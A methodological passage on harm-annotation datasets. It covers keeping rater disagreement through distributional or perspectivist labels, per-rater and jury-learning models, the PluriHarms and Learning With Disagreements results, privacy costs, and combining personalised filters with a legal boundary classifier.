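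Results at other cuts are the most useful of the five and require no extra grading if the graders used a scale. They let a company with a stricter or looser policy find the rate under that policy, and let anyone check whether the ranking of two systems depends on the cut. Evaluators who collected only yes/no labels can't report these results. They can still publish the share of raters behind each label, which lets readers vary the agreement threshold but not the severity cut.

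If an automated judge did the grading, the report should also name the model and version, give its instructions and cutoff, and describe the human labels used to check it. It should show the judge's agreement with people separately for each severity level and each system tested. It should give the same five facts for the human labels as for the main results, because the judge's decisions may reflect the cutoff used to make those labels.

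## Labels that keep the spread of judgments

Evaluators can recompute a violation rate at a different threshold only if the dataset builders kept the ratings, which they can do in two ways. With distributional labelling, they store how many raters gave each score, and a model learns to predict that spread. With perspectivist labelling, they store which rater gave which score, often with facts about the rater, and treat every rater's judgment as valid data.

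Suppose ten raters judge two comments, and four call each comment harmful. The distributional label is 40% harmful for both. But the same four people may have objected both times, or eight different people may have objected once each. In the first case, a platform could give those four people a stricter filter and keep the filter the same for everyone else. In the second, it would have to learn what each user finds harmful. Only perspectivist labels distinguish these cases. Distributional labels are easier to collect, because they don't require rater IDs and still work when each person rates only a few items.

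### The case for perspectivism

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) note in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* that most AI applications learn from labels supplied by a small team of experts or a large group of volunteers. Developers usually reduce those labels to a majority vote. They propose methods that include the differing opinions in the data instead.

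Cabitza and colleagues want to keep raters' separate judgments for tasks that people consider objective, such as medical decisions, as well as for judgments about language. If doctors disagree about whether a bone is broken, at least one of them is wrong, but their separate answers are evidence of how uncertain the diagnosis is. Readers can disagree about whether a mild insult does harm without any of them being wrong, and their separate answers are the information a team wants. Perspectivism therefore suits datasets that ask raters for their own opinions better than datasets that ask them to apply a written rule.

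The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* distinguishes weak perspectivism, which means collecting and analysing individual annotators' labels, from strong perspectivism, which also means using those labels in later stages such as training. A team that publishes individual votes but trains its classifier on the majority label is perspectivist only in the weak sense.

Another argument for the strong form is technical. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) illustrates it with two posts that contain the same phrase but go to different panels. Most of one panel finds the phrase offensive and most of the other doesn't, so the posts get opposite labels and the classifier is trained on a contradiction, even though every rater may have been consistent. A model that learns each rater's answers separately isn't trained on that contradiction.

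### One output per rater

Davani and colleagues built such a model on BERT, which turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. The model uses the same BERT for all raters, but has a small separate layer for each rater that turns the 768 numbers into the probability that this rater would call the post hate speech. If raters 3, 7 and 12 labeled a post, training compares only their three outputs with their answers, then adjusts their layers and the shared BERT. For a new post, the model predicts every rater's answer. The developer can take a majority vote of these predictions, count how many fall under each label or look at a single rater's prediction.

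The main test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters labeled about 4,800 posts each, which gave roughly three labels per post. The table shows how well the predictions matched the majority label and how long one training run took.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% | 21 minutes |
| Separate model for each rater | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% | 158 minutes |
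| Shared model, one layer per rater | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 22 minutes |

The shared model beat the majority-vote classifier by about two points, even though both were scored against the majority label. It also beat entirely separate models, because each rater's layer benefited from posts that only other people had labeled. But the majority-vote classifier's high recall and low precision show that it flagged many more posts, so a higher decision threshold might have narrowed the gap.

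The results were weaker for six emotions in Reddit posts, where the 82 raters had labeled very different numbers of posts. The shared model beat majority training on only two of the six. Some raters' training data had no positive examples of an emotion, so their layers couldn't learn to detect it. When the researchers kept only raters with more than 1,000 labels, the shared model beat majority training on four emotions, though the ranges of results still largely overlapped.

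The predicted votes also show where people are likely to disagree. If 12 of the 18 outputs are "hate" and six are "not hate", the variance is (12 × 6)/18² = 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. On the Gab posts, this variance averaged 0.049 when the model's label was right and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a platform could send high-variance posts to a moderator. The variance also followed the raters' actual disagreement more closely than the usual confidence measures did. However, a model trained directly to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. A team that only wants to find disputed posts can therefore use vote shares without knowing who cast each vote.

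Davani and colleagues warn that the method may require too much computation for datasets with thousands of raters. A layer for each of the 8,899 raters in Civil Comments would add about 14 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, but memory is probably a smaller problem than the lack of data, since most of those layers would have far too few ratings to learn from. Davani and colleagues suggest grouping raters who tend to agree and giving each group one output. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) found that this outperformed both majority-vote training and models of individual raters, and that it required less computation than the individual models. Because the groups are based on ratings, nobody has to disclose their ethnicity or religion, but a rater with unusual views still gets merged into the nearest group.

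### Simulating a chosen jury

A developer who has a prediction for every rater still has to decide whose predictions count. Taking a majority vote of all of them gives the most influence to whichever groups supplied the most raters. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose the panel. Their system works in four steps:

1. The developer fills twelve seats by description, for example four Black women, four conservative men and four people of any background.
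2. The system draws raters from the dataset who fit the descriptions and predicts each one's score for the new comment.
3. It averages the twelve scores and repeats the draw 100 times with different raters who fit.
4. It reports the median of the 100 averages, along with the share of juries that would have called the comment toxic.

The predictions come from a model built like a film recommendation system. It combines the text of the comment, the rater's ID and the groups the rater belongs to. Gordon and colleagues trained it on the comments from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, where most raters judged 20 each. It can predict a rater's judgments from so few examples because it also learns from similar raters.

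The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose the predicted scores average 1.4 in one group and 0.7 in another, and a comment counts as toxic above 1. With four seats for the first group and eight for the second, the jury's average is 0.93 and the comment passes. Giving the first group five of the twelve seats raises the average to 0.99, and giving it six raises it to 1.05. The smallest change that reverses the verdict is therefore two seats, and the developer can see from this how much the decision depends on the jury's makeup.

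An ordinary classifier's predictions differed from individual raters' scores by an average of 0.90 on the 0 to 4 scale. Adding group membership reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding rater IDs reduced it to 0.61. The recommendation model learns a separate set of numbers for each rater, which may be why IDs helped here but not in Fleisig and colleagues' text-based model. The error for Black raters fell from 1.12 to 0.65, close to the 0.62 for Asian raters. Jury learning also predicted mean scores better, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier on 550 comments with ten ratings each.

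The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries matching the makeup of the dataset's raters would have had. On average, 13.6% of the juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's, mostly on comments that the original raters had disagreed about more than usual.

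That figure combines the effect of changing the jurors with the effect of changing the model. A jury with the same makeup as the dataset would also disagree with the ordinary classifier on some comments, because the two models make different mistakes. Comparing the moderators' juries with that jury would show how much the choice of jurors matters.

The word "jury" can also suggest more consent than the jurors gave. They never see or discuss the comment, and they didn't agree to decide the case. A person who rated 20 comments for a research project may have simulated votes counted on millions. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could use a simulated jury to avoid blame, or choose one that excludes the people a comment targets. They recommend publishing the jury's makeup so that users can challenge it.

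### PluriHarms and predictions for one person

Personalised prediction estimates how harmful one particular person, rather than a panel, would find an item. The model can use facts about the person, scores they gave earlier or a written summary of their values. *PluriHarms*, published in January 2026, compares these sources using requests to AI systems as the items.

The researchers had a language model write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from completely harmless to plainly harmful. From the resulting 62,612 prompts they chose 150, most of them in the middle of the range. A hundred people in the United States rated all 150 for harm from 0 to 100, assuming that an AI system would give a helpful and accurate answer. The rating form gave examples only for the ends of the scale, with a question about Seattle's weather at 0 and a request for help with trafficking children at 100.

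Ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59), and people disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One of the most disputed prompts was a question about which objects academic studies mention most often in cases of self-harm. It could come from a researcher, a worried parent or a person at risk.

Features of the prompts, such as the type of harm, explained 27% of the variance in ratings, while raters' traits explained 2%. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more gave higher ratings, and raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. The 2% is low partly because the prompts range from harmless to grave, so most of the variance lies between prompts.

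A person's earlier ratings predict their other ratings much better than these traits do. The researchers gave models 100 rated prompts as examples and had them predict each person's ratings of the other 50. The examples included either the group's average ratings or the person's own. The table shows the average error in points on the 100-point scale.

| Model and method | Group averages | The person's own ratings |
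|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, rated examples | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5, rated examples | 25.6 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4.1, written summary of values | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| SafetyAnalyst, a specialised safety model | 36.1 | 31.1 |

Personal examples reduced GPT-4.1's error by 23%, and personalising SafetyAnalyst reduced its error by 14%. WildGuard, a guard model that the researchers didn't personalise, had an error of 36.4 using its probabilities and 40.3 using its yes/no verdicts, compared with 38.6 for random guessing. A yes/no verdict can only be 0 or 100 on this scale, so it is far from every rating in the middle.

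An error of almost 20 points is still large enough that, if a user wants to block everything above 50, the model will often be wrong about prompts the user would rate between 30 and 70. Some people also give high numbers to everything, so a model could reduce its error just by learning each person's average from the personal examples. The study's only simple baseline is random guessing, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from knowing how strict a person is and how much from knowing which harms they take seriously. Only the second would let a filter rank items differently for different users.

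### The Learning With Disagreements competitions

Researchers have compared many methods of both kinds on shared datasets in a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements. The first, in 2021, mixed text and images, and humour was its only subjective task. The second, in 2023, covered misogyny, hate speech and offensive language in English and Arabic. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, which used four text datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. None of these datasets concerns harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about harm ratings.

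Teams could predict the share of raters who chose each answer, the answer of each individual rater, or both. Earlier competitions scored predicted shares with cross-entropy, the loss used to train classifiers. It makes an awkward score because a perfect prediction doesn't always get zero. If raters split evenly and a model predicts exactly that, its cross-entropy is still 0.69. The 2025 competition used two distances that are zero for a perfect match:

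- **Manhattan distance**, for answers without an order, adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares. If 60% of raters call a reply ironic and the model predicts 80%, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.
- **Wasserstein distance**, for scales, also counts how far apart the answers are. If every rater gives a comment a 0, predicting that all of them will give a 1 has a distance of 1, and predicting that all will give a 4 has a distance of 4. Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases.

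Wasserstein distance is better for harm ratings on a scale because it counts mistaking a harmless comment for a slightly harmful one as a smaller error than mistaking it for a gravely harmful one. For predictions of individual raters' judgments, the competition used the share of wrong predictions or, on scales, the average distance from the score the rater gave.

Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The overall winner in both tasks, Opt-ICL, trained a language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement and then on each competition dataset. To predict a rater's answer, it showed the model as many of that person's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt. DeMeVa came second with ten examples per rater. Third was twinhter, a smaller BERT-based system that learned from pairs of a text and a rater, and it was the best at predicting individual raters' answers on the two smallest datasets.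 In Opt-ICL's tests, raters' earlier answers helped a great deal and their demographics hardly at all, which agrees with PluriHarms. However, one of the smaller systems did benefit from raters' nationality and ethnicity.

All three leading teams predicted each rater's judgment first and added up the predictions to get the shares. Their results don't prove that they had the best estimates of public opinion, because the irony data averaged about five raters per reply. If 30% of all people find a reply ironic, a model that predicts 30% will still miss the share in a panel of five by 17 points on average. A system can do better only by predicting how the particular people on the panel will judge the reply. Opt-ICL missed the share by 21 points on average, compared with 26 for always predicting the most common distribution. Knowing who the raters are helps teams in a competition that provides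 this information, but a platform can't use it to predict how the public would react.

Predicting individual raters' answers was also hard when there were many raters. For irony, with 506 raters, Opt-ICL got 28.9% of answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people, which a platform would need for new users.

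### Cost, privacy and caricature

Keeping ratings that a team has already collected costs almost nothing, but collecting enough of them for good predictions can be expensive. PluriHarms paid $15 an hour for sessions with a median length of 65 minutes. At that rate, 100 ratings of a prompt cost about $11, and five would cost about 54 cents. Using 100 raters per prompt is realistic for a test set but not for a million training examples. Personalised filters need ratings from the users themselves, and few users will rate 100 disturbing prompts before they can use a chatbot. PluriHarms found that choosing the examples most similar to the new prompt helped when the model had only 10 or 20 of a person's ratings, so this method may reduce the number each user has to provide.

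Models of individual raters also create a privacy risk that vote counts don't. Anyone with access to a model that has one output per rater can predict how a given rater would judge any text, including texts the rater never saw. If someone links a rater's ID to a name, the model becomes a possibly inaccurate profile of that person's views on race or religion. Davani and colleagues consider this risk especially serious for hate speech data with few raters. Gordon and colleagues add that a diverse jury may require facts about raters, such as sexual orientation, which attackers could recover from the data.

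When a model has few ratings from a person, it may predict that person's judgments from a stereotype of their group. Jury learning reduces this risk by drawing jurors from the actual raters instead of inventing a typical member of each group, and by showing the developer where each juror stands within the group. It also does not fill seats from groups with too few raters. These measures help only if the model has learned how people differ from their groups. Adding rater IDs cut the model's error from 0.81 to 0.61, which suggests that it had learned this, at least on average.

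A model can also learn that a rater is lenient without learning what that rater would object to. In *Personalization up to a Point*, Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the same toxic comments, with one output for each of several thousand raters, who averaged about 24 ratings each. They identified 155 raters as unusually lenient because they had often called comments harmless when the majority disagreed. For 62% of these raters, the model predicted "not hateful" for every test comment they had rated.

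### When personal filters meet the law

Moscato and colleagues wanted to know whether personalised filters would let through illegal hate speech. They used the European Union's definition, which covers public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. No dataset had labels for this definition, so they used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that includes 2,563 plainly hateful sentences and 1,165 similar ones that are not hateful.

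The personalised model matched raters' own answers better than a classifier trained on majority votes (macro F1 of 0.746 against 0.690), but it missed more hateful content on HateCheck.

| Classifier | Hateful HateCheck sentences detected |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 94.1% |
| Personalised, for most raters | 86.6% |
| Personalised, for the lenient raters | 41.8% |
| Boundary classifier | 99.6% |

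The boundary classifier in the last row is GPT-4o mini, a language model prompted with the EU definition and some clarifications. It outputs a yes/no verdict and a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the personalised model labels a text harmless but the boundary classifier labels it illegal with high enough confidence, the text counts as hateful for that user whatever their preferences.

With the required confidence at 95, these overrides raised the lenient raters' average F1 on HateCheck by more than 30 points. On ordinary comments, they changed average agreement with raters' own answers by less than 1% at every setting. Even at 85, only a third of raters had any decision overridden. About half of those raters got a filter that matched their answers better, and the rest got one that matched them slightly worse.

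The study shows that a fixed limit can apply regardless of personal settings, with little downside for most users. Its evidence about how often personalisation would break the law is weaker, partly because HateCheck includes hate against women and gay people, whom the quoted EU definition doesn't cover. Judging by its scores, the boundary classifier also flagged roughly one in six non-hateful sentences, so a platform relying on it would remove some legal speech for everyone.

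The lenient raters may not be extremists either. The researchers counted any rating above "not at all toxic" as hateful, so a person could qualify as lenient by rating rude remarks "not at all toxic". These people never rated the HateCheck sentences, so when the model predicted that they would accept a threat to shoot members of a religious group, it was extrapolating from their ratings of milder comments. Asking them directly would show whether they would accept such threats or the model's predictions are wrong. A platform would need the override in both cases, because its filter acts on the predictions.

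### What the spread is worth when a cut follows

A filter still has to block or show each item, and a legal limit has to be the same for everyone. If a team stores the spread of judgments, it can decide later how to turn them into binary labels, do so differently for different purposes, and check what each choice changes. With a five-step harm scale, this means storing five counts per item instead of one label. The table shows which later questions a team can answer from each kind of record.

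| Later question | Hard label | Distribution | Each rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a higher severity cut change the label? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would a lower agreement threshold change it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do the same people object to several items? | No | No | Yes |
| What changes if one rater proves careless? | No | No | Yes |
| Would a panel with a different makeup decide otherwise? | No | No | Only with facts about the raters |

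Suppose a company has five ratings for each of 100,000 prompts and decides that two harmful votes should be enough to label a prompt about self-harm harmful. It can relabel those prompts in seconds if it kept the vote counts. With only the majority labels, it has to collect new ratings for every self-harm prompt labeled safe, because it can't tell which ones got two harmful votes.

As earlier sections describe, the same counts can also be used to identify disputed items for extra ratings, create soft labels for classifiers, and train reward models that predict a spread of judgments.

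Keeping the ratings doesn't make a small panel more precise. With five raters, every agreement threshold above 20% and up to 40% requires two votes, so distinguishing a 25% threshold from a 35% threshold takes a larger panel.

Releasing every rater's scores under an anonymous ID allows the most reuse. If that could reveal who the raters are, a team can instead publish only how many raters gave each score to each item. Outside researchers can still change both the severity cut and the agreement threshold using these counts.
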